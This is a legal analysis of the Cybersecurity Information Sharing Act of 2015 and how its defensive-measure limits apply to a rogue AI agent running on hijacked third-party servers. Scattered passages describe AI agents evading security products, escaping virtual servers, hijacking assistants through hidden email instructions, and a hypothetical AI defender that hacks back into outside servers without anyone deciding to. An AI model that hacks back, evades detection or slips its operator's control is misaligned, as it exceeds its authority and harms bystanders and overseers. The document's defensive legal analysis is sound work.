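# Defensive Measures by Private Firms under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and Their Reach against a Rogue AI

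## What is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and why was it passed?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a United States federal law (6 U.S.C. 1501 to 1510) that permits private companies to monitor computer networks, run defensive measures on them, and share information about attacks with one another and with the government. Participation is voluntary. Congress passed the act on December 18, 2015, as part of a large spending bill, and President Barack Obama signed it the same day. Congress set it to expire after ten years, but a stopgap now keeps its protections in place until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

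People often confuse the act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency with the same initials that works to protect critical infrastructure from physical and cyber threats. A separate law of November 16, 2018, created the agency from an older directorate of the Department of Homeland Security, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2018). Writers in 2015 were already calling the bill "CISA", and some still call the law "CISA 2015".

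### Intrusions, and what companies do about them

An intrusion is an entry into a computer system without its owner's permission. *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* (Nolan, 2015), a Congressional Research Service report, uses "cyberattack" to mean a deliberate infiltration meant to take or destroy confidential information or stop the system from working. There had been many examples the year before. Hackers posed electronically as a contractor of the retailer Target and took the personal details of up to 70 million people and the card details of 40 million shoppers. An attack on J.P. Morgan Chase exposed contact information for about 76 million households. Another attack disrupted Sony Pictures' systems and exposed the personal details of thousands of employees.

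Intrusions tend to go through similar stages. The intruder probes the target for weak points, then enters through a flaw in the software or through an employee who unwittingly opens the way. Once inside, the intruder plants programs in the network and controls them from outside, through servers or accounts that security specialists call command and control. Theft or destruction follows. Each stage leaves traces, such as a suspicious address, the signature of a malicious file or a method of getting past a password check. The act calls these traces cyber threat indicators.

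Monitoring a network means checking its traffic and the machines on it for traces of an attack, including who logs in, which outside addresses the machines contact, and what arrives by email. Software does most of this by comparing traffic with known signs of attack and flagging anything unusual. A company can then defend the network by blocking an address, disconnecting an infected machine, deleting a planted program or canceling a stolen password. It can do all of this on its own equipment.

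A company that monitors its own network cannot see attacks on other companies. If a bank discovers that malicious programs on its network are connecting to a certain server, every other bank could block that server within minutes, but only if the first bank tells them. Industries had been setting up clearing houses for such warnings since 1998, when a directive from President Clinton called for them. By 2015 most specialists agreed that warnings needed to be shared faster and more widely.

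### Why companies hesitated before 2015

Before the Act, no federal law prohibited a company from protecting its own network. But courts might have applied several federal statutes written for other purposes to some of that work, and there was hardly any case law to show how they would.

The most awkward of these laws was the Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to intercept the contents of electronic communications in transit and lets the injured party sue. On a plain reading, software that scans incoming email for malicious text does this. Nolan's Congressional Research Service report examined two exceptions a company might rely on. The first makes an interception lawful if a party to the communication consents. But a network owner may not count as a party to messages that cross its network, and courts had held that telling people a company is able to intercept their messages does not amount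 to their consent. Notice clear enough to obtain consent also makes a detector much less useful. The second exception allows a provider of communications services to intercept messages where this is necessary to protect its own rights or property. This helps a provider guard itself, but is much less useful to one that wants to pass the contents of a message to a competitor in real time so that the competitor can protect itself, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that the exception did not cover the property of third parties.

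Stored messages came under a different statute, the Stored Communications Act, which restricts firms that offer email or storage to the public. Such a firm could share the numerical address from which a malicious email came, since an address is not content, but the Act restricted sharing the email's text. Eight states also generally required both sides of a communication to consent to its interception, so in principle an attacker could prevent anyone from inspecting the attack by refusing consent. Banks, hospitals, cable operators and telephone companies were each subject to their own privacy laws, none of which had an exception for cybersecurity.

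Competitors who exchange information also have to consider antitrust law. In one survey that Nolan cited, more than a quarter of IT professionals named anticompetitive concerns as a main reason for staying out of sharing programs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to settle the matter in April 2014 with a joint statement that technical threat data rarely contains anything a cartel could use, such as prices or output. But the statement did not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. Some lawyers also saw a legal risk in receiving warnings, because a company that failed to act on one could no longer call the attack unforeseeable.

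Nolan described some of these concerns as "more theoretical than actual" and thought negligence suits over cyberattacks would be very hard to win. The *Coalition Letter Strongly Opposing CISA* (2015), signed by the Brennan Center and others, went further, arguing that companies could already monitor their networks for threats to themselves and share what they found. That seems right, and it fits the Wiretap Act's exception for protecting a provider's own property, but the old law left doubt, mainly about the help that one company could give another. That doubt was enough to keep lawyers cautious, because a lawsuit costs money even for the side that wins. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), gave as a main reason for the bill that the prospect of litigation had discouraged companies from monitoring or sharing.

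### The failed bills and the law of 2015

The Obama administration sent Congress a package of cybersecurity proposals in May 2011, but Congress took more than four years to pass a law on information sharing. The House of Representatives acted first, approving the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act in April 2012 by 248 votes to 168, as Cassata (2012) reported in *House OKs cybersecurity bill despite veto threat*. The White House had threatened the veto in its *Statement of Administration Policy* on the bill. It objected that companies would not have to remove personal information before sharing, and that the bill treated domestic cybersecurity as a matter for intelligence agencies. It also objected that a company acting on threat information would be protected from lawsuits even if it had broken federal criminal law or someone had died.

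The Senate preferred a broader bill, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which also dealt with weak security at critical infrastructure such as power grids. In August 2012 it won a majority of 52 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, according to *Kaput* (The Next Web, 2012). The House passed a revised version of its own bill in April 2013, again under a veto threat, but *Cyber Bill Fails in U.S. Senate, but Online Privacy Concerns Live On* (Global Issues, 2013) described how it stalled in the Senate. By then the White House and the House disagreed about less than the veto threats suggest. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2013), the White House accepted that Congress should clarify existing law and offer "targeted" protection from lawsuits. It wanted the information to enter the government through a civilian agency, and companies to make reasonable efforts to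 remove irrelevant personal details.

Cyberattacks in 2014, especially the one on Sony, strengthened the push for an information-sharing law. The Senate committee saw the Sony attack as a shift from theft to destruction. The committee's new bill passed the Senate 74 to 21 on October 27, 2015.

Privacy groups opposed the bill throughout. The Brennan Center, the American Civil Liberties Union, well-known security researchers and others jointly complained that the government would automatically forward whatever companies sent it to the National Security Agency, and that police could use the material to investigate robbery or arson. They also thought the privacy rule was weak, because a company had to remove personal information only if it *knew* that the information was unrelated to a threat. The enacted law kept that test. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research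 Service, 2026) notes that inspectors general have since found no sharing of personal information that breached the act. That finding is reassuring about compliance, but it does not address the complaint that the act required too little.

Besides their privacy objections, the signatories feared that defensive measures would damage innocent bystanders' computers. They acknowledged that the bill's permission for these measures was narrower than in earlier bills, but they read it as still allowing harm that was significant but not "substantial". They also doubted that any company could guarantee that a countermeasure would affect only the company's own system.

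In December negotiators merged the Senate bill with two that the House had passed, and congressional leaders attached the result to a $1.1 trillion government spending package. Fifty-one groups protested in a letter the day before the vote, AFP reported in *Congress passes long-stalled cybersecurity bill* (2015), and Senator Ron Wyden called the final text worse than the one he had voted against in October. The package passed the House by 316 to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33, according to Drevna's *Congress Passes Omnibus Appropriations Package*. These votes are weak evidence of support for the act itself, because voting no also meant voting against funding the government.

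### What the act permits

The core of the law is section 1503, whose official text appears in GovInfo's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. It contains three permissions, each of them for cybersecurity purposes only:

- **Monitoring.** A private company may monitor its own information systems, and those of anyone else who has authorized it and consented in writing.
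- **Defensive measures.** A private company may apply measures that detect, prevent or mitigate a threat to its own systems, and to those of others who have consented in writing.
- **Sharing.** A company may give cyber threat indicators and defensive measures to other companies and to the government, and may receive them in turn.

All three authorizations apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This phrase let Congress override the Wiretap Act, state consent rules and other conflicting laws without having to address each law separately. The same section includes an exemption from antitrust law. Other parts of the act direct federal agencies to share more of what they know, set up an entry point for company reports at the Department of Homeland Security, and block certain lawsuits over monitoring and sharing. Much of the sharing is now automated through a federal program called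 Automated Indicator Sharing, and most of the indicators in it come from government agencies.

Under the own-network limit, a company may operate defensive measures only on its own systems and on those of other owners who have agreed in writing. The sponsors intended this limit. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Passes Landmark Cybersecurity Bill* (2015) told the public that the bill authorized no offensive countermeasures. Breaking into a computer that an attacker owns or is using is commonly known as hacking back, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorized access, already made it a crime in most circumstances.

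### When the intruder is an AI

Lawmakers in 2015 had human enemies in mind. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists. The act does not specifically address artificial intelligence, but its definition of a cybersecurity threat is broad enough to include it. This is because the Senate Intelligence Committee defined a threat by what an action may do to a computer system, regardless of who or what performs it.

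An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take many steps toward a goal without a human directing each one. The model is a very large file of numbers that needs powerful chips to run. A separate, fairly ordinary program gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model writes (such as opening a file or logging in to a server) and returns the results, which the model uses to produce the next command. The program and the model can run on different machines. Often a customer runs the program on a rented server while the model runs in its developer's data center, so the developer can cut the agent off by refusing its requests. If the developer has published the model file, anyone with enough hardware can run the whole agent, and the developer can't shut it off. An agent that obtains a password to another computer can start programs there too, as a human intruder would.

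A program's host is the company or person whose machines run it. Hosts include cloud providers and people who don't know that their office server has been hijacked. A rogue AI here means an AI system that acts on computers without their owners' permission and outside the effective control of its developer or operator. The definition applies whatever the system's goals are, and even if it has none. Some AI systems already have the technical skill to act this way. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser.

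Human intruders often hide by working through third-party infrastructure, meaning computers, accounts or services that belong to neither the attacker nor the victim. A rogue AI comes closer to needing such infrastructure, because software owns no hardware and has to run on a machine that belongs to someone else. The owner of that machine is usually not the attacker in any ordinary sense.

Suppose an AI agent has taken over a server at a small accounting firm and is using it to attack a hospital. The hospital may inspect its own traffic, block the firm's IP address and warn other hospitals, but the agent keeps running and can attack again from another address. Shutting it down would require interfering with the accounting firm's server. The firm is the sort of bystander that the act's critics wanted to protect, and it has not consented and may be unreachable. What may a company do when the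 AI attacking it runs on someone else's machine?

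## What may a company do to defend its own systems under the act?

The hospital in that example may run almost any protective measure on its own side of the connection, as long as the measure does not damage or break into other people's systems. Section 1503(b) of the act grants this permission in a single long sentence, and several of its limits depend on very short words.

### The permission, clause by clause

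The sentence that authorizes defensive measures begins "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) states that the act "plainly overrides any conflicting Federal criminal and civil laws". That statement concerns sharing, and the guidance does not have the force of law. But Congress used the same phrase for defensive measures, and there is no obvious reason to read it more narrowly there. The act also overrides state and local laws that restrict an activity it authorizes.

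The phrase does not expand the permission, though. The act overrides another law only where that law forbids what the act allows, so other laws still apply to anything a company does outside the permission.

The permission applies to any "private entity". Section 1501 of title 6 of the U.S. Code defines that term to include individuals, partnerships, charities and companies, along with their officers, employees and agents. It also includes state and local governments when they supply utilities such as electricity, gas or water. The definition excludes foreign powers.

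A company must act for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or a security vulnerability. The drafters meant this broadly. In the U.S. Congress' *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015), they wrote that a company also serves a cybersecurity purpose when, for example, it monitors its network to decide whether to use a defensive measure. A threat need only be an action that "may result" in an unauthorized effort to harm a system, so a company does not have to wait for damage before defending itself. Senator Wyden objected to the words "may result" in committee because he thought they would encourage companies to share information that had little to do with real attacks.

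One exception is that an action is not a threat if it only breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement. If an AI agent copies a shop's public price list against the website's terms, the shop cannot treat the copying alone as a cybersecurity threat, but it can treat the agent as one if it starts guessing customers' passwords.

Next come the words "applied to", followed by three kinds of system. As GovInfo's official text sets them out, a company may apply a defensive measure to:

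- its own systems, to protect its own rights or property;
- the systems of another non-federal party, such as a company, a person or a city, with that party's written consent and to protect that party's rights or property;
- federal systems, with the written consent of an authorized representative and to protect the government's rights or property.

The own-network limit comes from this list. The list does not include an attacker's computer or a bystander's computer that the attacker has hijacked. It makes no exception for emergencies and applies regardless of who is at fault.

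The list also requires that a defensive measure protect the owner of the system it is used on. Suppose the accounting firm from the earlier example agrees in writing to let the hospital's security staff work on its server. The act allows this only to protect the accounting firm. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1560* (2015), which the House sent to the Senate in April of that year, would have let the staff act to protect either party, but the final law kept the Senate's narrower wording. The difference will seldom matter, because removing an intruder from a server protects both the server's owner and the intruder's next victim. It could matter if the hospital wanted to keep the server offline for longer than the accounting firm needed, to be sure of its own safety.

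Consent must be in writing, and it must cover the operation of the measure. The Senate committee had ordinary commercial relationships in mind, and wrote about companies defending their customers' networks, as security contractors do. The act does not prescribe a form, so an email would probably suffice, and nothing in it prevents a host from consenting in advance. The definition of a defensive measure requires only consent, but the permission to operate one requires written consent. A company that acts on consent given by telephone therefore has no authority from the act until someone puts the agreement in writing.

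That company has not necessarily broken the law, however. Under its two closing rules of construction, the subsection authorizes no defensive measure except as it provides, and it does not limit "otherwise lawful activity". The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice confirm that the act creates neither a crime nor a right to sue for conduct inconsistent with its terms. A company that goes beyond what the act authorizes has to justify its conduct under the CFAA and other laws, as it would have before 2015. It may well succeed if the owner gave spoken permission, but generally won't if the owner gave none.

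A company that receives a cyber threat indicator from someone else may use it to run defensive measures, but still only on its own systems and those of consenting parties. A company that operates a defensive measure must also protect that measure against unauthorized access. This is a sensible precaution against an AI agent already inside the network, because an agent that can read the detection rules can look for ways around them.

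### What counts as a defensive measure

Congress originally defined "defensive measure" in section 1501(7) of the act. In December 2022, it used an annual defense authorization law to gather this and other cybersecurity definitions in one place. The definition now appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) as 6 U.S.C. 650(9), and section 1501 refers to it there. The wording is the same as in the U.S. Code (2020) except for a cross-reference for the term "private entity". The act's extension through September 2026 made no substantive changes, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

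The act first defines a defensive measure broadly, as any "action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that a company applies to an information system, or to information on it or passing through it, and that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. The threat may be "known or suspected", so a company can act on a reasonable alarm that turns out to be false. Because vulnerabilities count, repairing a flaw that no one has yet exploited is also a defensive measure.

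The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice give routine examples of defensive measures. They list a program that spots malicious patterns in incoming web traffic, a firewall rule that blocks a type of malicious traffic, an algorithm that searches stored traffic for anomalies, and a signature (a recognizable pattern) that helps detect a particular campaign of fraudulent emails.

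The definition then takes some measures out again. A measure does not qualify if it does any of four things to a system whose owner has not consented, or to the information on that system:

- destroys it;
- makes it unusable;
- provides unauthorized access to it;
- substantially harms it.

The word "substantially" modifies only the last of these. Unauthorized access disqualifies a measure even if it causes no damage, as the two departments point out in a footnote.

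Whether the act permits other kinds of harm depends on their degree, which the act does not define. The Senate Intelligence Committee knew that a measure on one network could affect others, and it intended to authorize measures that cause less than substantial harm elsewhere, even if the company foresaw or intended that harm. Suppose a retailer traces an attack to one machine at a cloud provider and blocks a whole range of the provider's addresses. Some of the provider's innocent customers won't be able to reach the retailer's website, but their computers will be intact, and the act very likely covers the block. The Brennan Center and its allies had read the bill correctly when they complained that it tolerated such lesser harm.

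### Where a measure operates and what it does elsewhere

A measure therefore has to meet two separate requirements, one about where it operates and one about its effects. Both concern other people's computers, but a measure can meet either one and fail the other.

Suppose a company traces an attack to an outside server and scans that server to find out which services it offers. The scan may be harmless and legal, but the act does not authorize it, because the company is scanning someone else's machine without written consent.

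Suppose the company programs its own router to respond to every attack by flooding the source with traffic until it stops working. The measure meets the location requirement because the company applies it to its own router, but it falls outside the definition because it makes another owner's computer unusable. If an AI agent were attacking from the accounting firm's server, the flood would hit the accounting firm. Decoy files and tracking beacons can raise the same problem in subtler forms, since they sit on the defender's network but have effects outside it.

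The permission and its limitation were easier to see in the House bill, H.R. 1560. One paragraph named the systems on which a company could operate a defensive measure, and another, headed "Limitation", dealt with harm to systems that the company did not own. The final law moved the limitation into the definition of a defensive measure, away from the permission, and since 2022 the two have been in different chapters of the code. The House bill would also have excluded any measure that made someone else's system inaccessible "in whole or in part". The final law omits those words, which leaves slightly more room for side effects.

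### Rented servers and employees' laptops

The permission covers measures applied to an information system "of" the company, while the exclusion protects systems "not owned by" it. The difference in wording doesn't matter for a server that the company owns and runs itself, but many companies use rented machines. A cloud provider commonly divides a physical computer into several virtual servers, which behave like separate machines, and rents them to different customers. The customer decides what runs on its virtual server, but the provider owns the hardware.

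In ordinary English, a rented virtual server is a system "of" the customer, much as a rented apartment is the tenant's apartment. But the exclusion in the definition of defensive measures depends on ownership. A customer that shuts down its virtual server to stop an attack makes unusable something it does not own, or at least does not wholly own, so the definition, taken literally, requires the provider's consent. The Senate committee report is of little help because it discusses a company's "own" networks but not rentals. In 2022 Congress added definitions of cloud service providers and managed service providers to the list that includes the definition of defensive measures, but it did not change the word "owned."

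A company that rents virtual servers usually has the provider's written consent for most of what it needs to do to defend them, because the rental contract normally lets it start, stop and erase them at will. That consent covers only what the contract allows. If an AI agent escapes from the virtual server into the physical computer underneath, the customer can't follow it there, because that computer belongs to the provider and may be running other customers' servers. A company that rents only an email or document service has less control. It can suspend its own accounts through the provider's settings, but it has to ask the provider for anything more.

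Employees' personal devices raise the same question on a smaller scale. Because a "private entity" includes its employees, a company might argue that an employee's own laptop is a system "of" the entity. This seems a stretch, since the more natural reading is that employees may act on the company's behalf, not that their belongings become company equipment. In any case, erasing an employee's phone destroys information on a device that the company does not own. An employer that lets staff use their own devices would be wise to get their signed consent first. Without it, the employer can still block a suspicious phone from the company network, because that measure applies to the network and doesn't alter the phone.

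### How Congress ruled out hacking back

Congress narrowed the permission as the bill progressed. In April 2015 Senators Heinrich and Hirono noted with approval that the Senate Intelligence Committee had tightened an earlier draft's definition of defensive measures. In its report, the committee recognized an "inherent right of self-defense" for networks and data, but limited it to a company's own systems and those of consenting customers. The phrase might encourage a company to strike back, but the committee denied any authority for "offensive" measures, such as breaking into another party's system and running code on it.

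The committee's bill did not fully carry out this intention. Its exclusion covered measures that destroyed, disabled or substantially harmed another owner's system, but did not mention unauthorized access. A company could have placed a bait document on its own server, with a hidden program that gave the company access to any computer where a thief opened it. The company would have been applying the measure to its own system, and searching the thief's computer need not cause substantial harm. The bill's text did not clearly prevent this, so anyone who objected would have had to rely on the committee's report.

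By October the senators managing the bill had closed the gap. On the day the Senate passed it, a senator who had been discussing the bill's privacy problems welcomed the managers' clarification that a company could not use defensive measures to gain unauthorized access to someone else's network (Congressional Record, 2015). The enacted definition includes the words "provides unauthorized access to", which were missing from the April version.

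When House and Senate negotiators settled the final text in December, they explained that the authorization did not include "hacking back", running code on another party's systems, or substantial harm of the kind that violates the CFAA. Their explanation is strong evidence of what Congress meant, because they gave it the same status as a conference committee's statement, the usual record of a compromise between the two chambers. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice reach the same conclusion in their guidance, and add that the definition expressly excludes any activity that would violate the CFAA. That slightly overstates the text, which never mentions the CFAA, but the activities excluded by the definition and those prohibited by the CFAA largely overlap.

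The phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" does not exempt a company from the CFAA when it breaks into an attacker's computer, though a lawyer could argue that it does. The phrase overrides other laws only for defensive measures that a company applies to the systems the act lists. Breaking into an attacker's computer does not meet the act's definition of a defensive measure, and the attacker's computer is not a listed system.

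### An AI agent on the company's own server

Suppose a freight company discovers an AI agent in its network. A process on a server the company owns carries out the agent's commands. The agent has stolen an employee's password, and it keeps a connection open to an outside server, which relays commands from a model running elsewhere. The company does not know who owns the outside server.

The company could start by cutting the connection. A firewall, which filters traffic between the company's network and the internet, can discard everything addressed to the outside server. The official example of a firewall rule concerns incoming traffic, but the definition covers any information "transiting" a system, so it includes outgoing traffic too. The outside server loses contact with one network and otherwise works as before, which is well short of substantial harm even if its owner is an innocent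 business. Once the connection is gone, the program on the freight company's server no longer receives the model's commands. The block won't be enough if the agent has opened other connections or managed to install a model on the company's own hardware.

The next step is to kill the process, which means forcing the program to stop. The company does this on its own server, without affecting anyone else's. The exclusion protects information as well as systems, and because the wording is clumsy, someone could quibble that it protects the intruder's files even on the victim's computer, since the victim does not own them. The intended meaning is clear from the committee's earlier version, which referred to data "on an information system not belonging to" the defender. The freight company may therefore delete whatever the agent has left behind. It may also keep a copy for investigators, because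 the act's definition of monitoring includes possessing information stored on a system.

Canceling the stolen password is a "procedure" applied to the company's own login system, so the act covers this as well. The company should also end any sessions the agent has opened, since a new password does not always log out a user who is already logged in. If the agent has used the freight company's account at a supplier, the company may change its own password there through the supplier's ordinary settings page. But if it finds the supplier's administrator password among the agent's files, the act does not authorize it to log in with that password, even to lock the agent out, unless the supplier consents in writing.

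Isolating the server cuts it off from the rest of the network and makes it unusable, at least for a while. But the exclusion protects only other owners' systems, so the act does not stop a company from disabling or even destroying its own equipment.

A defensive measure can affect outsiders. If the freight company's customers can't track their parcels for a day, their computers have suffered no real harm. An outage that brought down systems dependent on the server would be a harder case, because the act does not specify when a knock-on effect becomes substantial harm. The definition of an information system also includes industrial controls, so isolating the wrong machine could stop a pump or a conveyor belt. The committee recognized that defensive measures could have a significant impact "in physical space" and left these measures out of the act's protection from lawsuits.

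### Letting software respond by itself

A security team might need an hour to block the connection, kill the process, cancel the password and isolate the server, and the agent could spread to other servers in that time. Companies therefore have good reason to use software that detects an intrusion and takes these four steps automatically.

The act allows a company to automate its defenses. It lets the company "operate" a defensive measure, which can be a device or technique as well as an action, and nothing in the text requires a person to approve each step. One example of a defensive measure from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice is a technique for checking incoming email "in an automated manner" against content associated with a known threat. That technique only detects threats, but a firewall rule also acts on them, often thousands of times a day with nobody watching. The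 Senate committee's report also counts "sophisticated software tools" that protect a system against unauthorized activity as defensive measures. Elsewhere in the report, the committee hoped that companies would counter threats "at machine speed", although it was discussing the automated exchange of warnings.

Under the act, a threat must be "known or suspected". It makes more sense to look for that suspicion in the company's advance decision about which patterns should trigger a response than in the software that applies the decision. Software does not know or suspect anything, so requiring it to would rule out even ordinary firewalls, which Congress can hardly have intended.

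The text also doesn't limit how the software works, so the defender may itself be an AI agent. The same conditions apply to whatever that agent does, but compliance is harder to guarantee than with conventional security software, which has fixed responses that engineers and lawyers can check before switching it on. An AI agent with a general instruction to stop the attack might trace the intruder's connection to the outside server, find a working password in the intruder's files, and log in to shut the intruder down. The freight company would then have hacked back without any employee deciding to do so, and if it could no longer control its agent, that agent would also be a rogue AI.

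The departments advise companies to exercise "due diligence" when they develop and use defensive measures, so that the measures do not unlawfully access or damage other systems. For an AI defender, this should at least mean giving it passwords only for the company's own systems and preventing it from opening connections to the machines it is investigating.

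## Which lawsuits does the act block, and what is lost if it expires?

A company that keeps its defenses within its own network can still face lawsuits. An employee might sue because security software read a private email. A small business might sue because the company's warning to other firms named the business's hijacked server. A customer might sue because shipments stopped when the company isolated a server. If the company followed the act's rules, the act blocks the employee's suit and the small business's suit, but not the customer's.

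### Protection for watching and warning, but not for acting

Section 1505 in the U.S. Code bars lawsuits against private entities for monitoring, or for sharing or receiving cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Nobody may bring or continue such a suit "in any court", and the judge must dismiss it promptly. Prompt dismissal is most of the benefit, since companies had feared the cost of defending suits they expected to win.

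The company must have acted "in accordance with" the act, so the judge still has to check whether it did. Section 1505 does not protect a company that scanned an employee's own laptop without written consent. The act also does not expressly protect honest mistakes. If the small business's server had played no part in any attack, the business could argue that the server's address was never an indicator. The company's best answer would be that a threat need only be an action that "may result" in harm, which leaves room for reasonable suspicion.

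The protection also covers fewer entities than the permission to share. Any "non-Federal entity", including a city government, may share indicators, but section 1505 protects only private entities. A city that supplies no utilities could therefore be sued for warning others about an attack.

Before 2015, some lawyers worried that receiving a warning would oblige a company to act on it. Under section 1505, the act creates no duty to share, warn or act. A plaintiff could still find such a duty in negligence law or a contract, and use the warning as evidence that the company should have foreseen the attack.

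Section 1505 does not protect companies from lawsuits over operating a defensive measure. It refers only to monitoring and sharing, although the Congressional Research Service includes "implementing protective actions" among the activities the act shields. The omission was deliberate, given the Senate committee's concern about physical side effects. If a company writes a firewall rule and gives it to a competitor, section 1505 protects the company for sharing the rule and the competitor for receiving it, but it protects neither for using it.

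Ordinary security software both monitors and takes defensive measures. When a filter scans an email, finds a malicious attachment and deletes the message, the scan is monitoring and the deletion is a defensive measure. A sender who lost a sale because of the deletion would sue over the deletion, not the scan.

The permission to operate defensive measures still helps a defendant. Suppose the freight company from the earlier example isolates a server to contain an AI agent, and a customer sues over late deliveries. The company can't have the case dismissed under section 1505. But section 1503(b) authorizes the isolation "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides a statute that would otherwise forbid it. The company has to show that it acted on its own system, against a known or suspected threat, without substantially harming anyone else's system. Proving the last point may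 require expert witnesses and a trial, so the company could win because of the permission but be unable to end the case early.

The permission helps less against a claim for breach of contract. A promise to deliver within 24 hours is arguably not a "provision of law", and section 1507 of the act leaves private contracts in force. The customer could also claim negligence, arguing that the act let the company isolate a server but didn't excuse it for isolating the wrong one. Section 1505 preserves defenses available under other law, so a contract clause that excuses delays caused by cyberattacks may protect the freight company more than the act does.

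### The conditions for sharing

The U.S. Code gives a company two ways to remove unrelated personal information from an indicator before sharing it. The company can review the indicator and remove the information itself, or use software configured to remove it. The freight company's login records might name the employee whose password the agent stole, along with colleagues who were working at the time. The company must remove the colleagues' names. The employee's name is arguably related to the threat, but other companies can use the warning without it.

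A recipient must follow any lawful restriction the sender places on the information, such as a ban on passing it on. Both sender and recipient must protect it from unauthorized access.

Section 1504 of the U.S. Code adds a condition for sharing with the federal government. Companies that send indicators by email, web form or automated connection should use a channel at the Department of Homeland Security, except when a company is discussing an indicator it has already shared or a regulated company is writing to its own regulator about a threat.

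An email to the FBI about a new indicator fits neither exception. The act leaves companies free to report crimes and permits them to share indicators with any federal agency, but a company that sends the email may lose its protection from lawsuits over it. It is safer to submit the indicator to Homeland Security first and then discuss it with the FBI. A company should have both contacts ready before an AI agent starts moving between machines.

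Gold Eagle, a newer federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI discovers, raises the same problem. It resulted from an executive order of June 2026. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, advises companies to consider how Gold Eagle and similar projects handle liability and confidentiality. A vulnerability is a cyber threat indicator, so a company reporting one electronically should find out whether its report counts as sent through the Homeland Security channel.

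### Antitrust, secrecy and privilege

The act's antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures. It also lets them give one another "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat, so one hospital can lend security staff to a rival. It does not cover every agreement competitors might reach after sharing information. Suppose five cloud providers find that the same AI agent keeps renting servers under false names. They may swap the account details, but if they also agree to refuse all business from the company that developed the agent's model, they risk violating the ban on boycotts, which section 1507 preserves.

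Information that a company gives the federal government under the act is exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws. It could still become public in a criminal trial, because the act does not override laws that require disclosure to a defendant.

A company that shares information with the federal government also does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients out of court. This rule covers only what the company gives the government. If the company sends a competitor its lawyers' analysis of an intrusion, ordinary privilege law applies, and voluntary disclosure to an outsider usually ends the privilege. The company would do better to send only the technical details.

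Regulators may not use the shared information against a company's "lawful activities", though they may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules. This protection doesn't cover unlawful activities, and federal agencies may use the information to investigate certain crimes, including violations of the CFAA. If the freight company's AI defender had logged in to someone else's server and the company then reported everything the defender found there, the report could help prosecutors build a case against the company.

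### Which traces of an AI agent count as indicators?

All these protections apply only if the information meets the act's definition. The U.S. Code defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" malicious probing of a network, a way of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an intruder in, command and control, the harm from an incident, or another attribute of a threat.

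Most of what the freight company finds would qualify at least in part:

| What the company finds | Does it qualify? | What the company should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the server that relays the agent's commands | Yes, as command and control | Unrelated details about the server's owner |
| Addresses from which the agent probed the network | Yes, as malicious reconnaissance | Ordinary visitors in the same records |
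| An employee's stolen login | The method of theft qualifies | The password itself |
| The agent's account at a cloud provider or AI developer | Very likely, because it identifies the threat | Any working access key |
| Digital fingerprints of the agent's programs | Yes, if they help to identify the threat | Files that belong to the company's customers |
| Recorded prompts and commands | The passages that show a method of attack | Everything else in the recording |
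| The order and pace of the agent's actions | Yes, if they distinguish the agent from normal users | Records of normal users |

Account details may be more useful than internet addresses. An agent that runs on a commercial AI model contacts the same addresses as the customers of the model's developer, so blocking those addresses would cut off legitimate users too. An account number lets the developer find and close the account responsible.

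Fingerprints of programs are weak in a different way, because a small change to a program produces a new fingerprint. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes a June incident in which an attacker set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and find ways past them. An agent that can rewrite its tools this way makes a list of old fingerprints much less useful. The agent's habits, such as the order in which it searches a new network, may stay the same for longer.

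Recorded prompts are the most difficult item in the table. The program that runs an agent may keep a log of everything the model received and wrote. If it leaves that log on the freight company's server, investigators may learn the agent's task, methods and next targets. But the log will also contain whatever the agent read, which may include thousands of customer records. Only the information "necessary" to describe or identify the threat is an indicator, so a company that publishes the whole log shares much that the act neither authorizes nor protects.

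A similar difficulty arises when an attacker hides instructions in an email to take control of a company's AI assistant. The definition covers ways of causing "a user with legitimate access" to help an intruder unwittingly, and a court might doubt that software is a user. The definition should cover the hidden instructions anyway, because they are also a method of defeating a security control.

The category for any "other attribute" of a threat covers information that fits no other category, but only if no other law prohibits disclosing it. The older privacy laws therefore still apply to this information. Suppose an email provider recognizes an agent by a turn of phrase in messages the agent sends from customers' accounts. If the phrase counts only as an "other attribute", the Stored Communications Act may stop the provider from sharing it.

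Evidence about what an AI model might do is even harder to fit within the act's definition of a threat, which requires an action on an information system. A developer that catches its model attacking a computer during a test has seen such an action, but one that only infers from written tests that the model would be good at such attacks has not. Experts told GAO that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the law predates generative AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

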